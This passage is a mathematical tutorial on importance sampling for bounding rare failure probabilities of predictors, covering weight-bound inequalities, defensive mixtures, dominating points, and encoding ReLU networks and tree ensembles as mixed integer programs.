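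Two cases with 10,000 runs and $\delta = 5\%$ show how the bounds differ. The first is the one-tail problem with $N(4,1)$, where $\mu = 3.17 \times 10^{-5}$ and $B = 3.4 \times 10^{-4}$, and the sample is a typical one whose mean and variance match the true values. In the second, no run fails and $B = 0.003$.

| Method | What the tester must know | Upper bound, one-tail problem | Upper bound, no failures, $B = 0.003$ |
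|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | nothing | $3.28 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0 |
| Bennett | $B$ and the variance | $3.34 \times 10^{-5}$ | depends on the variance |
| Maurer, exact second moment | $E_q[Z^2]$ | $3.35 \times 10^{-5}$ | depends on the second moment |
| Empirical Bernstein | $B$ | $3.38 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Relative entropy | $B$ | $3.41 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |
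| Maurer with $E_q[Z^2] \le B\mu$ | $B$ | $3.43 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Hoeffding | $B$ | $3.58 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Failure count times $B$ | $B$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.0 \times 10^{-7}$ |

In the one-tail problem, the choice of bound hardly matters, apart from the failure count. A value of $B$ that is too large makes the bound looser but still valid. If the tester could prove only $B = 0.003$, nine times the true maximum, Maurer's bound from $B$ would be 27% above the estimate instead of 8%. The empirical Bernstein bound would be only 14% above it, because $B$ appears only in its last term, which shrinks like $1/n$.

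If $B$ is too small, every guarantee that relies on it is void. In the two-tail example, a tester might take $B$ to be the largest weight seen on a failing run, about $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$. The five bounds in the table that need only $B$ then have the same values as in the one-tail column, and all five, including the crude one from the failure count, are below the true $\mu$ of $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$. No finite $B$ is valid in this example, because the weight $e^{8-4x}$ grows without limit along the left tail. The empirical Bernstein bound also fails, even though it estimates the variance. The sample standard deviation is about $6.7 \times 10^{-5}$, the true one is about 2,400, and only the term with $B$ could allow for the difference. Maurer's inequality with the exact second moment does hold, but its bound of about 59 is useless because a probability is at most 1.

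So each inequality requires either $B$ or a moment of $Z$, and we cannot determine either from the sample, for the same reason that no diagnostic computed from it could reveal the missed tail. Owen notes that acceptance–rejection sampling, an older method that draws from $q$ and randomly discards some draws so that the rest follow $p$, also requires a known bound on $p/q$.

### The usual normal interval

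Most simulation studies instead report the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors as a 95% upper limit. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent runs is approximately normal. *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* (Hesterberg, 1995) gives finite variance as the condition for the theorem. The two-tail example has finite variance, so the upper limit would be right, but only once the simulation is long enough to hit the left tail many times. At 10,000 runs, the limit is below $\mu$ in all but about one batch in seven billion, whereas a valid 95% limit would fall below $\mu$ in at most one batch in 20.

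The interval can go wrong even where no region is hidden. In the one-tail problem, 100,000 plain runs produce 3.2 failures on average. A batch with no failures has a standard error of zero, so its upper limit is zero. A batch with one failure has an upper limit of $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$, which is still too low. About 18% of batches have zero or one failure, so the limit is too low more than three times as often as the nominal 5%. This happens because a low estimate tends to come with a low standard error. Owen warns of the same correlation when a tester combines several rounds of importance sampling with weights based on their estimated variances. For plain sampling, the tester can use exact limits instead, because the number of failures follows a binomial distribution.

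### Defensive mixtures

There is one way to obtain a weight bound without knowing anything about the failure region. The tester replaces $q$ with a mixture that draws from the input distribution itself a fixed share $\alpha$ of the time,

$$q_\alpha(x) = \alpha\,p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,q(x).$$

Because $q_\alpha(x)$ is at least $\alpha\,p(x)$, no weight can exceed $1/\alpha$. Hesterberg named $q_\alpha$ a defensive mixture and recommends $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.5. Mixing in plain draws loses little accuracy when $q$ is already good. He tested this on the upper 1% tail of a standard normal distribution, with 40 draws per estimate and 2,000 repetitions. The proposal $N(2.326,1)$, centred on the edge of the tail, reduced the mean squared error to about 1/36 of plain sampling's. With 10% plain draws the ratio was 1/33, and with 50% it was 1/19.

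The weight bound also limits the variance. Since $E[Z^2] \le \mu/\alpha$, the variance of one run is at most $\mu/\alpha - \mu^2$. For a rare failure, this bound is about $1/\alpha$ times the variance of plain sampling. In the two-tail example, mixing 10% of $N(0,1)$ into $N(4,1)$ reduces the relative second moment from $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ to about 44,000. A relative error of 10% then takes 4.4 million runs, down from about $10^{16}$, but plain sampling needs only 520,000.

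With $B = 1/\alpha$, every bound that uses only $B$ becomes valid with no further assumptions, but also very weak. If no run fails, the upper bound on $\mu$ is

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha n},$$

which is what $\alpha n$ plain runs without a failure would give. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 10,000 runs it is $3.0 \times 10^{-3}$, ten times worse than plain sampling with the same budget. In the two-tail example, about 85% of batches of 10,000 mixture runs contain no failure on the left, and their estimates are again close to $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. Maurer's bound with $B = 10$ is then $6.1 \times 10^{-3}$. It is correct, and 32 times the true value.

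A tester who has studied part of the input space can do a little better by splitting the problem. Let $R$ be a region where the tester has proved that weights are small, such as $x \ge 4$ in the example. Failures inside $R$ have a tight bound because their weight bound $B$ is small, while weights outside $R$ are bounded only by $1/\alpha$. The sum of the two failure bounds is valid if each is computed with half of $\delta$. If no run fails outside $R$, the bound for that part is $\ln(2/\delta)/(\alpha n)$, so certifying that the unexamined region contributes less than $10^{-9}$ takes about $3.7 \times 10^9/\alpha$ runs. It takes this many because only the plain draws in the mixture help in regions the tester did not suspect.

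Owen also points out that defensive sampling has no guarantee relative to the variance of $q$ itself, so the mixture can be much worse than an excellent $q$ used alone. Owen and Zhou addressed this in 2000 with control variates, which are quantities whose means are known in advance. The ratio $q_j(x)/q_\alpha(x)$ has mean 1 for each component $q_j$ of the mixture, so a tester can subtract multiples of these ratios and add back their known means. With the best multiples, the variance is at most the smallest $\sigma_j^2/(n\alpha_j)$ over the components, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of one run from $q_j$ alone and $\alpha_j$ is its share of the mixture. The tester therefore gets at least the accuracy of the best component's own draws without knowing which component is best.

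*Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) shows that the variance is jointly convex in the shares and the multiples, so a computer can reliably search for the best combination.

This result is of limited help for an upper bound. In the two-tail example, the best component is $p$ itself, so the guarantee is again the same as for $\alpha n$ plain runs. The adjusted outputs can also be negative, which rules out both Markov's lower bound and Maurer's inequality. The tester still has to estimate the variance from a sample, and that estimate will omit the contribution of any failure region the sample missed.

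### Certifying a set of starting states

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) combines a defensive mixture with the empirical Bernstein inequality to bound the probability that a random state from a viable initial set leads to a failure. A viable initial set is a set of starting states from which a controlled system, such as a car or a drone, behaves as required. Engineers usually compute such a set from a simplified model, so some states in it may fail in a more accurate simulator.

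Their method first searches for failures with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts outcomes and its own uncertainty. The method uses this model to choose which starting states to simulate, favouring uncertain ones near the boundary between success and failure. It then encloses the predicted failures in a polytope, a region with flat faces, and defines a uniform distribution over it. The proposal is a mixture of this uniform distribution, the surrogate, and the input distribution. If the input distribution has share $\alpha$, every weight is at most $W_{\max} = 1/\alpha$. (In their notation $\alpha$ is the surrogate's share, and the bound is $1/(1-\alpha)$.) The certificate is the empirical Bernstein bound above with $B = W_{\max}$. It is valid however poorly the Gaussian process predicts failures, because the weight bound does not depend on where the failures are. It does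 assume that the tester can compute both densities exactly.

In the first test, a car brakes behind another. The candidate set assumes that the car can brake at 8 m/s², but the simulated car manages only 3 m/s². The true failure probability, estimated from a hundred million plain runs, is 0.00845. The gap between the certificate and this value shrank almost in proportion to $1/n$, while the gap for an exact binomial bound on plain runs shrank like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The faster rate cannot last indefinitely, because the mixture always draws some safe states. This keeps the variance of $Z$ positive, so the square-root term dominates for large enough $n$.

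The second test uses a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables that must stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and an 85% share for the input distribution, the certificate is 0.0138 and the binomial bound 0.0143, while the true value is about 0.0137. The improvement is modest, and may be slightly smaller than these rounded figures suggest. Even a surrogate that matched the failures perfectly would give a certificate about 0.0002 above the true value at these settings. The learned polytope left out some failures, so taking the largest weight inside it as $B$ would have given no guarantee. The global bound $W_{\max} \approx 1.18$ was the only safe choice.

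Dietrich and colleagues ran both tests at failure probabilities near 1%, where plain sampling also works. For rare failures, the last term of their bound limits how small the bound can be. With the quadrotor settings, that term is $4.0 \times 10^{-5}$ for any surrogate, while a million plain runs without a failure would certify a smaller upper bound of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$.

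## What are dominating points, and how do they control the likelihood ratio?

The upper bounds that rely on a maximum weight $B$ are tight only when $B$ is not much larger than $\mu$. A defensive mixture always provides a $B$, but it is at least 1. For Gaussian inputs, a tester can get a far smaller $B$ from the geometry of the failure region. The tester centres the proposal on certain failing inputs, called dominating points, and checks that half-spaces through these points together contain every failure.

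### Moving the mean to the nearest failure

Let the input distribution be standard normal in $d$ dimensions, $N(0,I)$. Any other Gaussian $N(\theta,\Sigma)$ reduces to this case through the substitution $x = \theta + \Sigma^{1/2}z$, which measures inputs in standard deviations from the mean. The density falls with distance from the origin, so the most likely failing input $a$ is the nearest one. Write $\beta = \|a\|$ for its distance. The obvious proposal is $N(a,I)$, which gives the weight

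$$L(x) = \frac{e^{-\|x\|^2/2}}{e^{-\|x-a\|^2/2}} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta^2}{2} - a\cdot(x-a)\right).$$

Arief and colleagues call the term $a\cdot(x-a)$ the overshoot. It equals $\beta$ times the distance by which $x$ lies beyond the tangent plane, which passes through $a$ perpendicular to the line from the origin to $a$. The weight is exactly $e^{-\beta^2/2}$ on this plane and smaller beyond it. On the near side, the weight grows by a factor of $e^\beta$ for every standard deviation of distance from the plane. With $\beta = 4$, it is $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ on the plane, 0.018 one standard deviation in front of it, 1 at two standard deviations, and about 3,000 at the origin. These large weights affect the estimate only if the input is a failure.

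The weight depends only on the position of $x$ along the direction of $a$. If $x$ is an image with 784 pixels, the proposal shifts the noise in that direction and leaves the 783 perpendicular directions unchanged, so a high input dimension does not by itself inflate the weights.

If the failure region is convex, no failure lies on the near side. To see this, take any failing $x$. Convexity puts the whole segment from $a$ to $x$ in the region, and no point on it can be closer to the origin than $a$. So for every $t$ between 0 and 1,

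$$\|a + t(x-a)\|^2 - \|a\|^2 = 2t\,a\cdot(x-a) + t^2\|x-a\|^2 \ge 0.$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ go to zero gives $a\cdot(x-a) \ge 0$. So one shifted Gaussian is enough for a convex region, and every failure has a weight of at most $e^{-\beta^2/2}$.

A non-convex region can have failures on the near side. Suppose a predictor with two inputs fails when $x_1 \ge 4$ or $x_2 \ge 4$, and the tester centres the proposal on $(4,0)$. The failing input $(0,4)$ has the same density under $p$ as $(4,0)$, but its weight is about 3,000. The proposal almost never draws inputs near $(0,4)$, so the missed-tail problem returns.

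### A set of points that covers every failure

The remedy is to use several centres, so that every failure lies on the far side of at least one tangent plane. For inputs from $N(\theta,\Sigma)$, Bai and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on neural networks and random forests, call the members of a set $A$ the dominating points of a failure region $F$ if the set meets these conditions:

- Every $x$ in $F$ satisfies $(a-\theta)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-a) \ge 0$ for at least one $a$ in $A$.
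- Each $a$ in $A$ is the most likely failing input in its own half-space, the set of $x$ that satisfy this inequality.
- Removing any point from $A$ breaks these conditions.

For standard normal inputs, the inequality is $a\cdot(x-a) \ge 0$. Since $a$ is the point of its half-space nearest the origin, the second condition only requires $a$ to be a failing input. Arief and colleagues therefore define a dominating set as a minimal set of failing inputs whose half-spaces cover the failure region.

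Bai and colleagues (2021) note that a failure region can have more than one dominating set. For example, let a predictor fail when $x_1 \ge 1$, and also when $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \ge 2$. The points $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$ form one dominating set. The points $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ form another, because the half-space of $(1,1)$ is $x_1 + x_2 \ge 2$, which contains all the failures that $(1,0)$ leaves out. The point $(1,1)$ is not a local minimum of the distance to the origin, since the failing input $(1,0.9)$ is nearer. But the nearest failure, $(1,0)$, must belong to both sets, because any half-space in the definition that contains it must have it as its centre. The bound on the weights therefore holds for either set.

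Some regions have no finite dominating set. If a predictor fails everywhere outside a circle of radius 4, every point on the circle is a nearest failure and needs its own half-space. Piecewise linear predictors, such as networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), avoid this problem because their failure regions consist of finitely many convex pieces with flat faces. The nearest failure in each piece covers that piece, so these points together cover the region, and the tester can discard any that are redundant.

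### The bound on the weights

Given $r$ dominating points $a_1, \dots, a_r$, Bai and colleagues draw from the equal mixture

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^r N(x;\, a_i, \Sigma),$$

where $N(x; a_i, \Sigma)$ is the Gaussian density with mean $a_i$. Each run picks one of the points at random and adds Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the input distribution. The weight is then bounded on the whole failure region, and the proof is short. It is easiest to write for standard normal inputs, with $\beta_i = \|a_i\|$ and $\beta$ the smallest of the $\beta_i$.

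Take any failing input $x$. The covering condition provides a point $a_i$ with $a_i\cdot(x-a_i) \ge 0$. The mixture density is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as its $i$-th term, and therefore

$$L(x) \le \frac{p(x)}{\tfrac{1}{r}N(x;a_i,I)} = r\exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta_i^2}{2} - a_i\cdot(x-a_i)\right).$$

Dropping the overshoot, which is not negative, can only increase the right-hand side. So can replacing $\beta_i$ by the smaller $\beta$. The result is

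$$L(x) \le r\,e^{-\beta^2/2} \quad\text{for every failing } x.$$

For a general Gaussian the same bound holds with $\beta^2$ equal to the smallest value of $(a_i-\theta)^T\Sigma^{-1}(a_i-\theta)$.

The mixture does not have to be equal. If component $i$ has share $\alpha_i$, the argument gives $L(x) \le e^{-\beta_i^2/2}/\alpha_i$ in the half-space of $a_i$. The largest of these bounds is smallest when each share is proportional to $e^{-\beta_i^2/2}$, and it then equals

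$$B = \sum_{i=1}^r e^{-\beta_i^2/2},$$

which never exceeds $r\,e^{-\beta^2/2}$. With these shares, a distant dominating point adds hardly anything to $B$, whereas under equal shares every additional point adds a full $e^{-\beta^2/2}$.

### The two-tail example repaired

In the two-tail example the dominating points are the edges of the tails, 4 and $-3.6$, so $r = 2$, $\beta = 3.6$ and

$$B = 2e^{-3.6^2/2} = 2e^{-6.48} \approx 0.0031,$$

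which is 16 times the failure probability of $1.91 \times 10^{-4}$. Maurer's inequality for a known maximum weight then gives the number of runs that keeps the estimate from falling more than 10% below $\mu$ with 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\frac{B}{\mu} = \frac{2\ln 20}{0.1^2}\times 16.1 \approx 9{,}600.$$

Plain sampling has $B = 1$, and the same formula gives 3.1 million runs. Shares proportional to $e^{-\beta_i^2/2}$ send 18% of the draws to the right tail and 82% to the left. With these shares, $B$ falls to 0.0019 and the number of runs to about 5,900.

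The following figures compare these proposals with the earlier ones.

| Proposal | Largest weight of a failing input | Relative second moment | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N(0,1)$, plain sampling | 1 | 5,200 | 520,000 |
| $N(4,1)$ | unbounded | $1.6 \times 10^{14}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ |
| 90% $N(4,1)$, 10% $N(0,1)$ | 10 | 44,000 | 4.4 million |
| 50% $N(4,1)$, 50% $N(-3.6,1)$ | 0.0031 | 7.3 | 630 |
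| 18% $N(4,1)$, 82% $N(-3.6,1)$ | 0.0019 | 5.1 | 410 |

If 10,000 runs with the equal mixture give an estimate equal to the true value, Maurer's upper bound is $2.1 \times 10^{-4}$, about 10% above that value.

### Asymptotic optimality

Putting the bound on the weights into $E_q[Z^2] \le B\mu$ gives

$$\frac{E_q[Z^2]}{\mu^2} \le \frac{r\,e^{-\beta^2/2}}{\mu}.$$

This is useful only if $\mu$ is not much smaller than $e^{-\beta^2/2}$. The density at the nearest failure is proportional to $e^{-\beta^2/2}$, but the probability also depends on how much of the failure region lies close to that point. A region shaped like a thin spike can have the same $\beta$ as a half-space but a far smaller probability.

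The 2020 paper of Bai and colleagues settles this for piecewise linear predictors. If the input is Gaussian, $g$ is piecewise linear and $P(g(X) \ge \gamma) > 0$ for every threshold $\gamma$, then as $\gamma \to \infty$

$$-\log \mu = (1+o(1))\,\frac{\beta^2}{2},$$

where $o(1)$ stands for a term that tends to zero. In their proof, once $\gamma$ is large enough, the same flat faces always meet at the nearest failure, which moves along a straight line as $\gamma$ grows. A ball of some fixed radius around this point always contains a wedge of failures of the same shape. Integrating the Gaussian density over the wedge shows that $\mu$ is at least $e^{-\beta^2/2}$ divided by a polynomial in $\gamma$.

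This implies their main theorem, that the relative second moment of the mixture estimator grows at most polynomially in $\gamma$, so the estimator is asymptotically optimal. The number of dominating points does not invalidate this result, because it never needs to exceed the number of linear pieces of $g$.

Arief and colleagues prove a similar result by replacing the assumption that $g$ is piecewise linear with orthogonal monotonicity, which means that raising any coordinate of a failing input leaves it failing. The failure region then contains every input at least as large as $a$ in all coordinates, which rules out thin spikes. For standard normal inputs, this gives $\mu \ge \prod_i P(X_i \ge a_i)$.

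The degree of the polynomial can be as high as the number of inputs. For example, suppose a predictor outputs the smallest of its $d$ inputs and fails when all of them are at least $\gamma$. The failure region is convex and has one dominating point, $(\gamma,\dots,\gamma)$. Since the inputs are independent, the relative second moment is the one-tail value raised to the power $d$, which grows roughly like $(1.25\,\gamma)^d$. At $\gamma = 3$ it is 19 for two inputs and 2.6 million for ten. With ten inputs, a relative error of 10% would take about 260 million runs. That is still very few for a failure probability of $2 \times 10^{-29}$, but the tester could not predict so many from the theorem alone.

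Curvature has a similar effect on regions with smooth boundaries. A classical approximation from reliability engineering, the second-order reliability method, puts the failure probability near

$$\mu \approx \frac{e^{-\beta^2/2}}{\beta\sqrt{2\pi\det H}},$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how the boundary curves at the nearest failure and is the identity if the boundary is flat. With one dominating point, the ratio $B/\mu$ is therefore about $2.5\,\beta\sqrt{\det H}$. For a flat boundary this matches the one-tail example. If the boundary curves slightly away from the origin in 100 directions, so that each contributes a factor of 1.1 to the determinant, the ratio is 117 times larger. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026), in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events*, point out that the classical limit does not specify how rare the event must be, for a given dimension and curvature,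 before the approximation is accurate.

Wang and colleagues use the same approximation to build a better proposal than a shifted Gaussian. Most draws are Gaussian along a fitted quadratic boundary, then move an exponentially distributed distance from it into the failure region. A second component draws from the other side of the fitted boundary, where the fit may have left out some failures. Under explicit conditions on dimension, curvature and rarity, they prove that the squared relative error is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by the number of runs. In their experiments, the relative variance was sometimes several orders of magnitude smaller than with fully Gaussian proposals. The method assumes a single nearest failure with a smooth boundary around it, so it does not replace the mixture when failures lie in several directions.

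### Bounded predictors and the limit

The theorem of Bai and colleagues requires failures to remain possible at every threshold, which excludes random forests, one of the two kinds of predictor in their title. A random forest averages one leaf value from each tree, so its output cannot exceed the average of the trees' largest leaf values. For thresholds above that bound, the failure region is empty and $\mu$ is zero, so the limit $\gamma \to \infty$ has no meaning. The condition also excludes networks whose output is bounded above, such as those that return a probability.

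Their experiments keep the threshold fixed and shrink the input variance $\sigma^2$ instead. One test compared the shifted Gaussian with a uniform proposal over a square containing all failures. The predictor was a forest of three trees with two inputs and a single dominating point at $(3.05, 2.65)$. As $\sigma^2$ fell, the relative error of the shifted Gaussian roughly doubled, while that of the uniform proposal grew about eightfold.

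A different, standard theorem covers a fixed failure region and shrinking noise, with $1/\sigma^2$ as the rarity parameter, and Bai and colleagues (2021) include a proof. The mixture is asymptotically optimal for any fixed shares if the region has finitely many dominating points, does not contain the input mean, and has no infinitely thin part. A forest's failure region is a finite union of boxes, so it can satisfy all three conditions. The conclusion is slightly weaker than a polynomial bound, since it shows only that the relative second moment grows more slowly than any exponential in $1/\sigma^2$.

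A certificate for one predictor at one threshold needs neither theorem, because the theorems only concern how many runs a tight bound takes. The proof that $L(x) \le r\,e^{-\beta^2/2}$ used only the Gaussian density and the covering condition, so it holds without taking a limit or assuming that $g$ is linear, unbounded or continuous. Once a tester has a finite set of points whose half-spaces contain every failure, $B = r\,e^{-\beta^2/2}$ is a valid maximum weight, and the inequalities that turn $B$ into an upper bound apply for any number of runs.

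The covering condition even gives an upper bound without any simulation. The probability of a half-space at distance $\beta_i$ is the normal tail $P(N(0,1) \ge \beta_i)$, so

$$\mu \le \sum_{i=1}^r P(N(0,1) \ge \beta_i).$$

In the two-tail example this is exact, because the half-spaces are the failure region. In general the half-spaces also contain safe inputs, and the runs are used to estimate how much of their probability comes from failures. For the predictor that fails when two inputs are both at least 3, the half-space bound is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$, about six times the true value of $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$. If 10,000 runs give an estimate equal to the true value, Maurer's upper bound is $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$.

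Small errors in the covering condition raise the weight bound only slightly. If a numerical solver can guarantee only that every failure lies no more than a distance $s$ in front of some tangent plane, with $s$ below $\beta$, the bound becomes $r\,e^{-\beta^2/2 + \beta s}$. At $\beta = 4$, a tolerance of 0.01 standard deviations raises $B$ by about 4%. Leaving a whole group of failures outside the half-spaces can have a much larger effect. At $\beta = 4$, a failure three standard deviations in front of the plane can weigh about 160,000 times as much as one on it.

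### Gaussian mixtures and other light-tailed inputs

A single Gaussian is often a poor model of real inputs, such as traffic that behaves differently in dry and icy weather. Bai and colleagues extend their method to inputs drawn from a mixture of $k$ Gaussians $N(\theta_j,\Sigma_j)$ with shares $\pi_j$. The tester finds a separate set of $r_j$ dominating points for each component $j$, because the most likely failure depends on the component's mean and covariance. The proposal picks component $j$ with probability $\pi_j$, chooses one of its dominating points at random and draws from a Gaussian centred at that point with covariance $\Sigma_j$.

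On the failure region, the density of each input component is at most $r_j\,e^{-\beta_j^2/2}$ times the density of the matching part of the proposal, where $\beta_j$ is the distance to the nearest failure under that component. A ratio of two sums of positive terms cannot exceed the largest ratio of matching terms, so

$$L(x) \le \max_j\; r_j\,e^{-\beta_j^2/2}.$$

The estimator is again asymptotically optimal under the same assumptions on $g$. The bound can be loose when an unlikely component causes most of the failures. If icy weather has a 1% share but produces nearly all crashes, $B/\mu$ is about 100 times what it would be for icy weather alone. Drawing from the icy component half the time reduces this factor to about 2.

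Outside the Gaussian family, moving the mean generalises to exponential tilting, which multiplies the input density by $e^{s\cdot x}$ and rescales it to integrate to one. Let $\Lambda(s) = \log E_p[e^{s\cdot X}]$ be the logarithm of the rescaling factor. For a given failing input $a$, the tester chooses the vector $s_a$ that makes $a$ the mean of the tilted distribution. The weight is then

$$L(x) = \exp\!\big(-I(a) - s_a\cdot(x-a)\big), \qquad I(a) = \sup_s\,\{s\cdot a - \Lambda(s)\}.$$

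The function $I$ is the rate function of large deviations theory, and $I(a)$ measures how unlikely inputs are to fall near $a$. For standard normal inputs, $I(a) = \|a\|^2/2$ and $s_a = a$, which recovers the earlier formula. The definition of dominating points stays the same, except that $I$ replaces squared distance and the half-space becomes $s_a\cdot(x-a) \ge 0$. The same proof then bounds the weight of every failure by $r\,e^{-I(a^*)}$, where $a^*$ is the failing input with the smallest $I$. Arief and colleagues trace this kind of mixture to earlier work, including a 1990 paper by Sadowsky and Bucklew. *On Monte Carlo estimation of large deviations probabilities* (Sadowsky, 1996) unified and extended earlier special-case proofs that tilted distributions are asymptotically optimal.

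*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling*, the supplement to the paper by Arief and colleagues, includes worked cases for gamma and Laplace inputs. The simplest gamma case is an exponential distribution with mean 1 and failure at $x \ge 20$, which has probability $\mu = e^{-20} \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-9}$. Tilting gives an exponential distribution with mean 20. The largest weight of a failing input is then $20e^{-19} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7}$, or 54 times $\mu$. For a threshold $t$, this ratio is $e\,t = e\log(1/\mu)$, so it grows only in proportion to $\log(1/\mu)$.

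Tilting requires $\Lambda(s)$ to be finite for some nonzero $s$ in the direction of the failures. Heavy-tailed distributions such as the Pareto, whose density falls only like a power of $x$, do not meet this condition. If the inputs are independent and have continuous distributions, the tester can convert each one to a standard normal variable by matching quantiles, which leaves the failure probability unchanged. But the predictor is generally no longer piecewise linear in the normal variables, so the dominating points are harder to find.

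## How are the dominating points of a neural network or random forest found?

A tester can find the dominating points by plotting the failure region when the predictor has two inputs, but needs an optimisation solver when it has ten. Huang and colleagues proposed a search that calls such a solver repeatedly, and Bai and colleagues extended the search from basic ReLU networks to pooling, convolutional and normalisation layers.

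### Cutting away one half-space at a time

Measure inputs in standard deviations from the mean, so that the input distribution is $N(0,I)$. The search begins with the nearest failure $a_1$, the input that minimises $\|x\|^2$ subject to $g(x) \ge \gamma$. The tester then removes the half-space beyond the tangent plane at $a_1$ and looks for the nearest failure in what remains. After $k$ points the problem is

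$$\min_x \|x\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad g(x) \ge \gamma, \quad a_i\cdot(x-a_i) < 0 \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,k.$$

Its solution becomes $a_{k+1}$, and the search ends when the solver reports that no input satisfies all the constraints.

Each cut shrinks the set of candidates, so the points are found in order of distance from the origin. None of them is redundant, because no point lies in another's half-space. The cuts keep later points out of earlier half-spaces. An earlier point cannot lie in a later half-space because it is no farther from the origin than the later point, which is the nearest point to the origin in that half-space.

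The last solve makes the proposal certifiable. If no input satisfies $g(x) \ge \gamma$ together with all the cuts, then every failure lies in at least one half-space. This covering condition implies the bound $L(x) \le r\,e^{-\beta^2/2}$ for every failing input.

The earlier solves need no such proof, because the bound holds for any failing inputs whose half-spaces cover the failure region. If the solver stops early and returns a failure slightly too far out, the nearer failures stay in the search and the tester may end up with more points. A tester could even take the points from a fast gradient-based attack, but failures may remain after the attack stops finding them. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) compared a strong attack of this kind with an exact solver on networks that classify handwritten digits. On one network,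 with the largest perturbations they allowed, the attack found errors for 39% of the test images and the solver found errors for 49%.

### A neural network as linear constraints

When $g$ is piecewise linear, a mixed integer program can represent $g(x) \ge \gamma$ exactly. Each layer's output becomes a set of variables, and linear constraints connect it to the previous layer's output. Fully connected layers, convolutions and average pooling are linear, as is normalisation once training has fixed its parameters. The other layers involve a maximum, which requires binary variables.

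A ReLU unit turns its input $s$ into $y = \max(s,0)$. Suppose the tester has proved that $l \le s \le u$, with $l < 0 < u$. One binary variable $z$ and four inequalities then describe the unit:

$$y \ge s, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le uz, \qquad y \le s - l(1-z).$$

With $z = 0$, the second and third inequalities give $y = 0$, and the first then requires $s \le 0$. With $z = 1$, the first and fourth give $y = s$, and the second then requires $s \ge 0$. A unit whose input cannot change sign is called stable, and it needs no binary variable because its output is either always zero or always equal to its input.

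Max-pooling outputs the largest value $s_i$ in a small window. The constraints use one binary variable per value to mark the largest:

$$y \ge s_i, \qquad y \le s_i + (1-z_i)(u-l), \qquad \sum_i z_i = 1,$$

where $l$ and $u$ now bound all the values in the window. Tjeng and colleagues use a smaller constant for each $i$ and drop any value whose upper bound is no higher than another value's lower bound.

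A classifier usually ends in a softmax layer, which turns scores into probabilities. The class with the highest score also has the highest probability, so the tester can leave the softmax out. If the right class is $c$, the classifier fails when some other score $s_j$ is at least $s_c$:

$$s_c \le s_j + (1-z_j)(u-l) \ \text{ for } j \ne c, \qquad \sum_{j\ne c} z_j \ge 1.$$

This counts ties as failures. The cuts are linear and need no new binary variables. The number of variables and constraints grows in proportion to the number of units.

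The bounds $l$ and $u$ usually come from interval arithmetic, which propagates a range for each input through the network layer by layer. Solving a linear program for each unit gives tighter bounds but takes longer. Overly wide bounds slow the solver down but keep the encoding correct. If the bounds are too narrow, the encoding excludes valid inputs, and the solver may then report that the remainder is empty when it still contains failures.

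### Two units by hand

Take two standard normal inputs and a network with two hidden units,

$$g(x) = \max(x_1 - 1,\,0) + \max(x_2 - 1,\,0),$$

which fails when $g(x) \ge 3$. If each input lies between $-6$ and 6, each unit's input lies between $-7$ and 5. The two binary variables allow four cases:

| Active units | What failure requires | Nearest failure | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $0 \ge 3$, impossible | none | |
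| unit 1 only | $x_1 \ge 4$ and $x_2 \le 1$ | $(4, 0)$ | 16 |
| unit 2 only | $x_2 \ge 4$ and $x_1 \le 1$ | $(0, 4)$ | 16 |
| both | $x_1 + x_2 \ge 5$, with $x_1, x_2 \ge 1$ | $(2.5, 2.5)$ | 12.5 |

The first solve returns $(2.5, 2.5)$ and adds the cut $x_1 + x_2 < 5$. This cut removes all failures with both units active but leaves $(4,0)$ and $(0,4)$, whose coordinates add up to 4. The next two solves return those points, in either order, and add the cuts $x_1 < 4$ and $x_2 < 4$. In the fourth solve, each case contradicts a constraint, so no failures remain and the search ends with three dominating points.

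The failure probability is about $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$. An equal mixture of three Gaussians at these points has a maximum weight of $B = 3e^{-6.25} \approx 0.0058$, or 23 times the failure probability. Making the mixture shares proportional to $e^{-\beta_i^2/2}$ lowers $B$ to 0.0026, about ten times the failure probability.

A solver can avoid listing every case by letting each $z$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy, and using the answer to discard whole groups of cases at once. This works badly when the bounds are wide, as in the example. At $x = (0,0)$ both units output 0, but with $l = -7$ and $u = 5$ the relaxed constraints allow each to output up to 2.5. The total of 5 exceeds the threshold, so the origin counts as a failure in the relaxed problem. The solver then has to fix both binary variables before it can prove anything. With $U$ unstable units there are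 up to $2^U$ cases.

### A tree ensemble as linear constraints

A decision tree applies a series of tests such as "is $x_i \le c$?" and outputs the value stored at the leaf it reaches. An ensemble, such as a random forest, outputs the sum of its trees' outputs, weighted by $\lambda_t$. In *Optimization of Tree Ensembles*, Mišić (2017) wrote a mixed integer program for finding the input with the largest prediction, which Huang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues each adapted.

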